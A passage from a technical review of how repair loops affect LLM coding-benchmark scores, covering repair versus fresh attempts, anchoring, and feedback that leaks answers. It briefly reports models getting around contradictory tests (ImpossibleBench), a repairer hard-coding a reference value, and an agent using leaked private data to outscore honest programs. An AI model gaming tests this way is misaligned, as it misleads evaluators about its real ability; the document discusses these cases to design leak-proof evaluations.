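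- On contest problems, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) found that crashes and compile errors made up 8% of GPT-4o's failures and 30% of Claude's. Most of Claude's were compile errors, which the study links to badly formatted output.
- In the scheduling study described earlier, 81 of the 98 failed scripts crashed.
- On large optimisation problems, *FrontierOR* (2026) classified about a third of the errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 as implementation errors, such as undefined variables. For several other models, missing or wrong constraints were the largest group.
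- In Cangjie, a little-known programming language, *CangjieBench* (2026) found that most of GPT-5's failures came from using the syntax of other languages.

A blind repairer may have fewer errors to fix when the model is stronger. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), syntax errors fell from 27% of attempts with GPT-4 to 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. But the Cangjie result shows that even a strong model can make many such errors in an unfamiliar language, and perhaps with an unfamiliar solver library.

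These limits don't show how often a blind repairer would succeed. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). When a Python program crashes, their system, Healer, gives a language model the code, the error message and the current values of the variables. The model writes a short piece of code to run in place of the part that failed, and the program continues. Healer doesn't give the model a separate problem statement, though Sun and colleagues don't say whether they removed task descriptions from the code.

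When Healer used GPT-4, 73.0% of the crashed programs kept running and 38.7% gave the right result, so nearly half of those that kept running gave a wrong answer. Ignoring the error and continuing gave the right result only 4.3% of the time, so GPT-4 did much more than suppress the crash. Sun and colleagues also tested crashes from LiveCodeBench, because GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen its problems in training. On these, 76.6% of the programs kept running but only 17.0% gave the right result.

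In the notation used earlier, the 38.7% corresponds to f(1 − d) + (1 − f)g, the share of crashed programs that count as right after repair. Splitting it into earned and unearned credit requires knowing f, the share whose solution was right before the crash. The figure is also only a rough guide to results in a benchmark loop, because Healer changes the state of a running program without fixing the faulty code, and because Sun and colleagues checked each result on a single test. A program that passed that test could still fail the benchmark's other tests.

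## Does repair achieve more than the same number of fresh attempts?

The gains in the previous section are the differences between a model's score after repair and its score on the first try. Some of that gain would appear even if the repair prompt were useless, because a model that answers a problem twice has two chances to get it right. Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time. It fails twice in a row 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so two independent tries raise its success rate to 64% without any repair.

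An evaluator therefore can't fairly compare one model's score after repair with another model's score on a single attempt. A second model that solves the same task 50% of the time is better than the first, but its single-attempt score would be lower than the first model's 64%. If it also had two attempts, it would score 75%.

The obvious alternative to repair is fresh resampling, in which the model answers the original problem again without seeing its failed program. Papers often call this blind resampling, but it differs from problem-blind repair, which hides the problem rather than the code. The two methods have matched budgets if each gets the same number of attempts or tokens.

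### Estimating the score from k attempts

The usual measure of success over several fresh attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent programs from a model solves the problem. To estimate it, an evaluator draws n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. (Earlier, c stood for the share of programs that crash. Here it is the number of correct samples.) The estimate is

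pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random selection of k contains no correct program. The evaluator calculates this for each problem and averages the results.

For example, suppose 4 of 10 programs are correct and k is 2. Both programs are wrong in 15 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate is 1 − 15/45, or about 67%. Another set of ten programs might contain three or five correct ones and give a different estimate. The estimator is unbiased, so for a model with a true success rate of 40%, these estimates average exactly 64%. Putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)² instead would give an average of only 61.6% with ten samples.

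The evaluator also can't work out pass@2 from the benchmark's average score. Suppose a model solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. It scores 40% with one attempt but only 48% with two, because a second attempt doesn't help with the problems it can't solve. The evaluator has to generate the extra programs, or at least estimate the success rate on each problem.

### More first drafts or more repairs?

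*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repair with the same number of fresh attempts, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS. A model wrote several first drafts. If none passed the tests, it received the problem, a failed draft and the error, then wrote an explanation of the mistake and a corrected program. The researchers compared the pass rate with pass@k for fresh attempts, setting k to the total number of drafts and repairs.

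For GPT-4 on APPS, the result depended on how it divided its budget:

| First drafts | Repairs per draft | Total programs | Pass rate relative to fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 times |

For instance, if fresh attempts solved 60% of the problems, the first arrangement would solve 63% and the second about 58%. Olausson and colleagues suggest that more first drafts make it more likely that at least one is close enough to a correct program to repair. Ten repairs of the same poor draft all start from code that may be too flawed to fix.

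Comparing the methods by the number of programs generated slightly favours repair, because it leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations. The researchers also compared the methods by total tokens generated and found the same overall trends.

Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the error. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, or either of them wrote the explanations for Code Llama, the weaker model solved more problems at every budget tested than it did with fresh attempts. In a smaller experiment, people explained the errors in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. The share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with its own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. On a cursory reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people.

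This matters for a benchmark with a separate repairer. The model that wrote the explanations had the problem statement, so it could recognise a faulty approach and suggest a better one. Any gain over the weaker model's fresh attempts therefore includes help from the stronger model. Matching the number of attempts rules out luck, but it doesn't show which model produced the gain.

### Does seeing the failed program help?

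Unlike the prompt for a fresh attempt, a repair prompt includes the model's failed program, a statement that the program was wrong, and usually details of the error. To separate the effects of these, researchers can add a placebo, which is a similar prompt that leaves out the information they want to test.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python problems. Every prompt contained the problem. The placebo prompt also included the model's failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect. Another prompt included the failed program, the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. A fourth prompt added an instruction to diagnose the failure in words first. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

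| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice (placebo) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test result | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Repair with test results raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but fresh resampling raised it by 18.3. The model did better without seeing its old program, but an evaluator who tested only repair would conclude that the feedback had helped. For the largest model, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

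The test results had no detectable effect beyond that of the placebo at any size. They came from the same tests that Verma used for scoring, which should, if anything, have given that condition an advantage.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When a model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% with fresh resampling. A longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding solved examples of other problems had no detectable effect.

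### Tasks that eight attempts had failed to solve

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used harder cases and more detailed controls. Its experiment had 290 task-model units, each pairing a programming task with one of three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In each unit, the model had already written eight programs that all failed the public tests. It then wrote four more under each of five conditions, which the paper calls arms. A unit counted as solved in an arm if at least one of those four programs passed both the public tests and a set of hidden tests.

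| What the model saw besides the task | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh resampling) | 26 |
| A failed program | 8 |
| Facts from failed tests | 15 |
| A failed program and those facts | 26 |
| A failed program and generic reminders (placebo) | 11 |

The facts were the inputs and expected outputs of up to six public tests that the program had failed. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general statements, such as "the result is deterministic for the same inputs".

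Fresh resampling solved 25 units that the model didn't solve when shown only its failed program, while the reverse happened 7 times. One might have expected repair to do better, because İşcan chose tasks on which eight earlier attempts had failed. Adding the facts recovered the whole loss. The reminders did much less, so the content of the facts seems to have mattered.

However, repair using both code and facts only tied with fresh resampling. Each method solved 20 units that the other missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.4 points in favour of fresh resampling to 4.4 points in favour of repair, so either method could have a real advantage.

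İşcan also tested a version of the fresh prompt that included the instruction to write a corrected, different solution but showed no code. It solved 23 units, so the instruction probably didn't cause the failed-code prompt's poor results. But the failed-code prompts were about three times as long as the fresh ones, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the code from that of the extra length.

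The headline numbers make the benefit of the facts look more certain than it is. In a separate sample of 60 units, the placebo did slightly better than the facts, solving three of the four units that only one of them solved. This sample was too small to be conclusive, but Verma's larger comparison also found no benefit. İşcan's result may differ from Verma's because İşcan used only tasks that the model had already failed eight times, or because İşcan showed more tests.

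Whether repair helps may also depend on the quality of the earlier program. When İşcan looked back at the results, code plus facts did better than fresh resampling where the earlier program passed at least a third of the public tests, and worse where it passed none. But a new experiment on 69 of the more promising cases didn't confirm this. Code plus facts solved six more units than fresh resampling, which could be chance, and only one more than the placebo.

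That measure of quality would also be a poor guide for crashed programs, because a program with a sound formulation and one misspelt function call passes no tests even though it is almost correct.

### Small edits or a new program?

A repairer could avoid copying a whole failed program by rewriting only the part that seems to be wrong. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this on larger models, with 26 to 32 billion parameters. The method finds suspicious lines by comparing which tests run them. For each line, it calculates

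s = n_f / √(N_f (n_f + n_p))

where N_f is the number of failing tests, n_f is how many of those run the line, and n_p is how many passing tests run it. If both of two failing tests run a line and no passing test does, the line scores 1. If six passing tests also run it, the score falls to 0.5.

The three models produced 488 failing programs across three benchmarks. Only 44 of them (9.0%) had a failing public test that pointed to a usable place to edit. The largest group, 212 programs, passed every public test and failed only hidden ones, so a repair loop that relied on public tests would never have tried to fix them.

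To get enough cases for a comparison, Jha also used a stronger set of tests to find suspicious lines, which raised the number of usable programs to 177. Each program got 16 attempts at rewriting those lines and 16 fresh attempts. The rewrites solved 3 cases that the fresh attempts didn't, while the fresh attempts solved 40 that the rewrites didn't. About 4% of the rewrites and 10% of the fresh attempts were correct.

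A real repair loop wouldn't have the stronger tests. On the 44 programs that public tests could localise, the result was also 10 to 2 in favour of fresh attempts, but this wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The size of the effect varied by model. It was clear for two Qwen models and for a Mistral model that Jha tested separately, but not for Gemma.

The placebo here was to rewrite an equally long stretch of unrelated code. Editing the suspicious lines solved 11 cases that the placebo missed, and the placebo solved one that those edits missed. Targeting the suspicious lines therefore probably helped, although the difference wasn't clear for any single model. Even so, editing them was no better than starting again.

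Almost half the targeted edits put back exactly the code that had been removed. When Jha widened the typical edit from one line to five, this happened less than 5% of the time, but fresh attempts still did better, so repetition explains only part of why targeted edits did worse.

An edit took an average of 22 generated tokens, compared with 371 for a new program. But 16 targeted edits solved 6.8% of the cases, fewer than the 10.1% solved by a single fresh attempt. Edits did better only when the token budget was too small for one complete program.

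### Repeating a call that just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured copying more directly. Six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters worked in a simulated office, calling functions for tasks such as looking up contacts and creating events. Gumaan took a correct call, introduced a mistake, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after seeing it fail.

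Seeing the faulty call and its error message made the models more likely to repeat the call. Their average probability of choosing it from four possible calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The same happened with three of the models on faulty Python programs, where Python itself produced the error messages.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The presence of the failed call in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect, and making the error message more detailed changed almost nothing. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. In the Python experiment, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to copy the faulty program, but their tendency to copy it was far stronger.

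A result from Gumaan seems to contradict the studies above. Gumaan let a model with 0.5 billion parameters work through 24 office tasks on its own. When Gumaan deleted each failed call so that the model could start again from a clean prompt, the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%.

This happened because the model always chose its most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same call. Verma, İşcan and Jha all added randomness to their retries, so their models could produce something different each time. Fresh attempts are only useful if they can differ, so an evaluator who runs a model deterministically would have to change that setting to compare fresh attempts with repair.

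### Do stronger models gain more from repair?

In the previous section, more capable models often repaired a larger share of their failures. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results here. The gains in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, for example, are measured from each model's first attempt, and a model that is better at repair is probably also better at solving the problem afresh. Olausson and colleagues found that success rates for repair and fresh attempts tend to rise together, which makes it hard to predict which will do better.

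Some evidence suggests that repair compares better with fresh attempts for stronger models. Verma tested six configurations from two model families and found that seeing the failed program did less harm as the model's first-attempt score rose. The placebo scored 13.8 points below fresh resampling for the weakest configuration, which solved 20.1% of problems on the first try, but 1.9 points below for the strongest, which solved 70.9%. This is probably because a stronger model's failed program is closer to correct, so staying close to it does less harm. Similarly, Gumaan found that the larger models within a family copied less.

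Fresh attempts may also gain less on the problems a stronger model fails. In the earlier example, a model solved half the problems 80% of the time and the other half never. After one attempt, 60% of the problems remain unsolved, and five-sixths of those are ones it never solves. A second attempt succeeds on only about 13% of the unsolved problems, even though the model's average success rate is 40%. Repair could do better if the error message helps with problems the model never solves in a fresh attempt. This fits the results of Olausson and colleagues, who found that repair gained more on harder problems. On the hardest group in APPS, GPT-3.5 solved up to 34% more problems with repair than with fresh attempts.

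Jha's models were larger than Verma's and still did worse with repair, but they could rewrite only a few lines, while Verma's could replace the whole program. Jha also cites an experiment by Luan and colleagues with the opposite result. In systems of several cooperating models, targeted interventions repaired 20.2% of 536 failures, compared with 6.9% for unguided reruns.

So showing a model its failed work seems to do less harm when the model is more capable, and can give it a modest advantage, as it did for GPT-4. How large that advantage is for the best models of late 2026 remains unclear, because none of these experiments included them.

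### What applies to a repairer that can't see the problem?

A problem-blind repairer cannot make a fresh attempt because it isn't shown the problem, so the finding that fresh attempts often beat repair is no reason to ask it to start again. The finding also doesn't show that the repairer performs poorly, because the studies counted how many problems a model solved, while a blind repairer is supposed to recover the solution that the tested model has already written.

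For the same reason, anchoring may be an advantage here. A model that is trying to solve a problem does worse if it stays too close to a bad program, but a blind repairer is meant to stay close. Gumaan's models copied mistakes that someone else had introduced, so anchoring doesn't depend on a model having written the code itself and may well affect a separate repairer. Anchoring would still be a problem if the repairer also copied the faulty line.

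The benefit of İşcan's facts doesn't apply to a blind repairer, because those facts include expected outputs, which it doesn't receive. Verma's finding that feedback adds nothing over a placebo may not apply either. Most of that feedback presumably described wrong answers, whereas an error message about an undefined name points directly to the fault. An evaluator could test this by giving the repairer the same crashed programs twice, once with the real error message and once with only a notice that the program crashed.

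Jha's edits come closer to blind repair than the other methods do. The models seem to have worked from the surrounding code without a separate copy of the problem, although some programs may have contained a description of the task. If the models didn't see the problem, part of the advantage of fresh attempts came from seeing it. Most of the programs were probably wrong in substance, so an evaluator would want a low success rate from a repairer that isn't meant to solve them. But the comparison with blind repair is only an analogy, because Jha used test results to choose which lines to edit.

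Blind repair still needs a fair baseline, and a score after repair shouldn't be compared with another model's score without repair. But pass@k is not the right baseline for a loop that repairs only crashes, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs is correct, while the loop stops at the first program that runs, even if it is wrong. In the matching baseline, the tested model writes a new program from scratch only after a crash, and the first program that runs is scored.

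The earlier illustrative example shows the difference. In it, 50% of first programs are right, 20% crash and the true figure is 62%. The comparison here assumes that these rates are the same for every problem and every fresh attempt.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.0% |
| One new attempt after a crash | 60.0% |
| New attempts until a program runs | 62.5% |
| Problem-blind repair | 61.8% |
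| Two attempts, with credit if either is right (pass@2) | 75.0% |

In this example, fresh attempts after a crash come close to the true figure, and the tested model writes all the code. This baseline would be easy to add to many benchmarks. However, it works well here only because sound and unsound programs crash at similar rates.

Drawing fresh attempts until one runs would fail if the tested model made the same slip in every correctly formulated program. In the first section's example of a weaker model, all the correctly formulated programs crashed, and the only programs that ran were wrong. If fresh attempts followed the same pattern, the score would be zero, however many correct formulations the model produced. Models do repeat slips, such as the wrong imports in the scheduling study. A blind repairer can correct such a slip, while a fresh attempt may repeat it.

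## Can the feedback itself give away the answer?

Hiding the problem from a repairer does little good if the feedback reveals the answer. An error message about a misspelt function rarely contains anything about the problem, but a failed test may print the correct output, and a critic that has read the marking scheme may point out exactly what is missing. As discussed earlier, the repairer may also learn about the problem from comments in the code or remember it from training.

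### Three messages about one program

In case B of the plant example, the tested model left out the limit x ≤ 2 and misspelt `optimize`. The correct answer is 10, but the program returns 12 once the spelling is fixed. The table shows how a repairer that hasn't seen the problem could respond to each of three messages about this program.

| Message | What the repairer could do |
|---|---|
| The model object has no attribute `optimise` | Correct the spelling. The program then returns 12, and the harness rightly marks it wrong. |
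| Assertion failed: expected 10, got 12 | Add a constraint that lowers the result to 10, or write 10 into the code. |
| The best plan is two tonnes of each product, which earns 10 | Add a constraint that leads to this plan, or write the plan into the code. |

The failed assertion shows that the program's profit is too high, which suggests a missing constraint. Adding x ≤ 2 would bring the profit down to 10, but so would requiring at least two tonnes of the second product or cutting the total output from 4 tonnes to 3⅓. A harness that compares only the profit would accept all three changes, although only x ≤ 2 is in the problem. The message with the full plan rules out the smaller total, but not the minimum for the second product.

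The repairer could also skip the optimisation and print 10. An optimisation benchmark often has just one reference value per problem, so a repairer that knows this value can get full marks without a working program. In a benchmark that tests a function on many inputs, a hard-coded value passes only the test it came from. Models do sometimes take shortcuts to pass tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that leading models of the time often got around tests that contradicted the task. Hiding the tests almost stopped this but also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

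Even a bare verdict of "wrong" can give away the answer if the repairer gets enough tries. The earlier example had four equally likely versions of the problem: a limit of 1, 2 or 3 tonnes, or no separate limit. A repairer that knew these options could try each limit in turn and identify the right version within three verdicts of "right" or "wrong". ChatGPT received these verdicts in the blind test on Java contest programs, but a crash-only loop doesn't provide them.

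### What test results add

The harness determines how much a failed assertion reveals. In the Java experiments of *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a failed assertion showed only that the program had failed, with no location or stack trace. Other harnesses also print the input, the expected output and the actual output.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these details help. Four models had up to five attempts at each of 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a harder variant of HumanEval. In one condition, the attempts were independent. In another, the model saw its earlier attempts and learned only that they had failed. In a third, it also saw up to two failed tests per attempt, with the expected and actual outputs. These tests came from the set that decided the score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

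| Model | Independent attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the bare verdict added 8 points and the test details another 56. On 45 problems from a second benchmark, MBPP Pro, the details raised the models' scores by 18 to 36 points over the verdict alone. The prompt included instructions to fix the general logic and not to hard-code the cases. But the scores don't measure how well the models complied, because a program that fits only the tests would also pass.

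Yen and colleagues also found tasks where the feedback revealed a function name the model needed. In 15 of the 100 coding tasks they started with, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or getting it from the feedback. On one of these, Sonnet 4.6 received the name in a failed test, renamed its function without changing the logic, and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash received the same message but kept its original function name through all five attempts.

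The researchers left these tasks out of the comparison above. The missing name was a defect in the benchmark, so supplying it makes the score fairer. These tasks still show that an error about an unknown name isn't always about the library. If the name comes from the tests, the error message contains part of the specification.

### Critics that have read the marking scheme

Some benchmarks mark an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria the answer must meet. Yen and colleagues used 30 tasks from one of these, CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge. One task is to review a podcast for ethical and safety problems.

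Five models each made a first attempt and up to four more. Depending on the condition, the later attempts were independent, or the model was told only that it had failed, or it received criticism from a model that could or could not see the rubric. The researchers selected the later attempt that met the most criteria. The table shows the percentage of the initially failed criteria that this attempt met.

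| Model | Independent attempts | Told only that it failed | Critic without the rubric | Critic with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

On average, criticism from a model without the rubric helped no more than a new attempt, while criticism from a model with the rubric doubled the share of criteria repaired. Opus 4.7's first attempt didn't meet every criterion on any of the 30 tasks. Within five attempts, it met every criterion on 15 tasks when the critic had the rubric, and on 2 when the attempts were independent.

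A critic can reveal a criterion without stating it outright. One criterion in the podcast task required the review to label each issue with one of three status levels. The critic asked whether the labels were consistent with "the expected three-level scheme", and the model could learn from that question what to change.

The comparison used a small sample of thirty tasks per model. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the critics also differed in more than the rubric. The critic with the rubric was the model itself and gave direct instructions, while the critic without it asked questions. For the other three models, both critics asked questions, and the rubric still added 28 to 42 points. All the models were producing written answers to tasks they could see, so the results apply to blind repair of crashed code only by analogy.

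*RefineBench* (2025) found a similar pattern on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most models improved a great deal with feedback based on a checklist, but gained little when they revised their answers without it.

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of help for code. GPT-4o compared each model's program with the correct reference program and wrote the feedback an expert might give. The researchers checked that this feedback didn't leak the reference code. With ten rounds of it, plus compiler messages, GPT-4's score rose from 46.0% to 92.5%. CodeLlama 7B, a much weaker model, rose from 21.8% to 55.2%, above GPT-4's first-try score. So a critic can pass on much of a solution without copying any code, which a check for copied code won't detect.

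### Listing the options

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested which parts of a feedback message help a model most. In each of 50 text-based games generated by TextWorld, the model had to write a winning plan of up to four commands. If a command was impossible at that point in the game, the model received a message and tried again, for up to four attempts in total.

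In one game, the model's plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. Ray and Goyal compared four messages for failures like this:

- The basic message gave the command's position in the plan and said that it was not allowed.
- A more precise message identified the failed command by its position and its text.
- A fuller message, in ordinary sentences, added a list of up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point.
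- The fourth message gave the same information as the fuller one in labelled fields.

| Message | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, out of 50 | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 | 8 |
| Position and text of the failed command | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus allowed commands, in sentences | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus allowed commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The message with labelled fields raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 42 for Llama, compared with the basic message. Most of the gain came from the list of allowed commands. Without the list, a more exact description of the failure helped little, and the labelled format made almost no difference.

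The list spared the model some of the planning, because working out which commands are possible requires keeping track of where things are and what has changed. In the spork game, one of the 12 listed commands was to take the spork from the chest, and the model's next plan used it to win. But the list didn't identify the winning move. With the fuller message in sentences, Qwen still lost 15 games, and only 2 of them ended with a command that wasn't allowed. In most of the others, it presumably wrote a plan that was allowed but didn't reach the goal.

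Crash feedback can include a list of options without giving away the answer. Recent versions of Python suggest corrections for some misspelt names, and a harness could list every function in the library. These options come from the software and would be the same for every problem. But if the harness listed the constraints in the reference solution, a repairer could copy a constraint such as x ≤ 2 from the list.

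### When does a diagnosis become part of the answer?

A message is safe if the harness could have produced it without access to the problem, the tests or the reference answer. An error about `optimise` is safe, and so is a full list of library functions. "Expected 10" is not safe. A critic's hint that the plan uses too much raw material is also unsafe, because that information must have come from somewhere other than the code.

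More detailed feedback doesn't always help the repairer more. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, asked ten models to repair 265 programs that could leave data half-updated or repeat their work if the computer crashed midway. The original tasks hadn't mentioned crashes, but every repair prompt stated the crash-safety requirement and that the program didn't meet it. Adding a diagnosis from an automatic check of the code raised the success rate by 4.9 points on average, while adding the exact crash that caused the failure raised it by 3.2 points.

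With the vaguest prompt, the four strongest models already repaired between 85% and 96% of the programs. Every prompt stated the requirement, so the experiment can't show how much difference stating it made, but more detailed prompts could add little. Likewise, in case B, one sentence about the two-tonne limit would reveal far more than a long error message about `optimise`.

A hint can also give away the answer without containing names or code. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes hints that a language model wrote after seeing the correct fix. The hints could not include file, function or variable names, line numbers or code. An earlier hint of this general type told the model to add a default branch to the end of a switch statement, which describes the whole repair. That is acceptable for a compile error, because the compiler had already reported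 an error in the statement. In case B, the same method might produce "add an upper limit to the more profitable product", which contains no names or numbers but reveals the missing constraint.

### What working systems let through

*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* hides the test code from the model, which could otherwise write special cases for the tests. But the same tests produce the failure messages that guide the repairs, and they also decide the final score. Of 596 generated checks that compiled but failed the tests, 260 passed after repair with this feedback. The researchers found no passing check that hard-coded the test results, though they accept that repeated feedback may have led models to fit the tests in other ways.

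Many of the original tests required an exact output. The researchers relaxed these so that a check only had to report the right kind of issue, which probably left less to copy from the feedback. A failed test would then show that a report was missing, but not the wording the original test had required.

The harness in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) is stricter. It gives feedback only from visible tests and runs the hidden tests once, on the final program, so the hidden tests cannot affect the prompts, the feedback or the decision to stop.

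*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program's output can leak private data. In the system it describes, an agent writes programs and submits them to a server, which runs and scores them. On one task, the agent got back whatever its programs printed, including private data, and later programs used that data to outscore the best honest program. The researchers therefore withhold from the agent both the printed output and the exception messages of the scoring run.

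That rule would also remove the error messages that a repair loop depends on. The agent can manage without them because it has its own workspace with the task's public files, where it can run a program and find errors before submitting. A benchmark could similarly use one run for repair and a separate run, with private data, for scoring.

*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) seems to do the opposite. It is a benchmark in which models turn descriptions and tables of data into optimisation programs. One of its debugging prompts gives a model the problem, the program, the program's wrong answer and the correct answer, and asks it to explain the difference and propose a fix. In a repair loop for tested models, this prompt would give away the correct answer.

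However, Liu and colleagues use the prompt only to build the benchmark's reference solutions. They took the problems from older benchmarks and needed a program that reproduced each known answer. The tested models get one attempt with no debugging, and a program that doesn't run scores zero for correctness.

Showing the answer can still cause mistakes in a reference solution. In the plant problem, a program that requires at least two tonnes of the second product also returns 10, so a model could "repair" the reference with the wrong constraint. This would matter because NLData2Opt also scores tested models on how closely their formulation matches the reference. Liu and colleagues run the reference solutions and also have language models review them, which should catch some of these errors.

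### What should a crash-only error message contain?

A repairer that fixes only crashes needs much less information than most of these systems provide. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* adds a record of the program's values at each line when a test fails, but not when a program crashes, because its designers consider that the ordinary error message already shows where a crash happened. For a problem-blind repairer, the harness could include:

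- the type of error and its message
- the line that failed and the calls that led to it, within the tested model's own code
- general facts about the software, such as library versions and function signatures
- a note if the program ran out of time or memory.

It should leave out:

- the reference answer, expected outputs, test inputs and test code
- any score or verdict on a program that ran
- anything the program printed
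- advice from a person or model that has seen the problem, the tests or the answer.

Standard error messages need some editing to meet these rules. When a Python program crashes, the message normally shows every line of code that was waiting for a result, including lines that belong to the harness. If the harness checks the answer in the same step as it runs the program, the repairer might see this:

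```
File "score.py", line 12, in <module>
    assert best_profit() == 10
File "answer.py", line 6, in best_profit
    m.optimise()
AttributeError: 'Model' object has no attribute 'optimise'
```

The program has crashed on a misspelt function, but the error message also contains the correct answer. The evaluator can avoid this by running the program on its own, saving its result, and comparing that with the reference answer in a separate step. The harness can also delete any lines in the message that don't come from the tested model's program.

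Data files can cause a similar leak. Suppose the program reads the raw-material limit from a table and crashes because it can't convert the text "2 tonnes" into a number. The error message will contain the limit. The harness could send "# tonnes" instead, which still shows the repairer that the program has to remove the unit. Or it could run the program on an invented table with the same layout and send the errors from that run, although some crashes happen only with the real data.

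An evaluator can check for both kinds of leak before testing any models. The evaluator replaces the reference answers, tests and private values with false ones, keeps the layout of the data the same, and reruns a set of crashed programs. Some programs may now crash in a different place because their data has changed, and the evaluator can set those aside. If any other message changes, apart from details such as the time, it contains something the repairer shouldn't see.

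## Whose ability does a repaired score measure, and how should it be reported?

Even if the feedback gives nothing away, a repaired program is the joint work of the tested model and the repairer. An evaluator who reports one number for it may be describing any of three things about the tested model:

- The score as generated is the share of problems the model solves when the harness runs its first program unchanged. A company needs this number if it plans to run the model's code without anyone checking it.
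- The self-repair score is the share the model solves when it can run its program, read the errors and fix them. It is the best guide to how the model will do as an agent that debugs its own work.
- The solution score is the share of problems for which the model's underlying solution was right, whether or not its code ran. It matters to an engineer who can fix Python but doesn't know how to formulate a scheduling problem.

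An evaluator can observe the first two directly but has to estimate the solution score, usually by having someone else repair the code. If the repairer also improves the solution, the result measures what the model and the repairer can do together rather than the model's ability alone. That result is still useful to someone who will use the same pair.

### Scheduling scripts before and after correction

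The scheduling study by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues reports both a score as generated and an estimate of the solution score for the same 162 scripts. Three models each wrote three scripts per problem with each of three methods. The simplest method was a single call to the model. In another, the model was an agent that could look up the solver's documentation. In the third, one agent wrote the formulation and a second agent, with access to the documentation, turned it into code.

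The researchers ran every script once, then compared each failed script with their own reference model and corrected only the script's implementation errors, such as misused library functions, Python mistakes, wrong file paths and stray text around the code. They did not change the sets, parameters, variables, constraints or objective, and they ran the corrected script under the same 60-second limit. The table shows the percentage of scripts that reached the reference value. Each model's figures cover 18 scripts per method.

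| Method | Model | As generated | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.2 | 77.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.1 | 61.1 |
| | All three | 14.8 | 68.5 |
| One agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| | GPT-5 | 33.3 | 77.8 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.9 | 83.3 |
| | All three | 33.3 | 77.8 |
| Two agents | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 77.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 61.1 | 83.3 |
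| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.0 | 72.2 |
| | All three | 59.3 | 77.8 |

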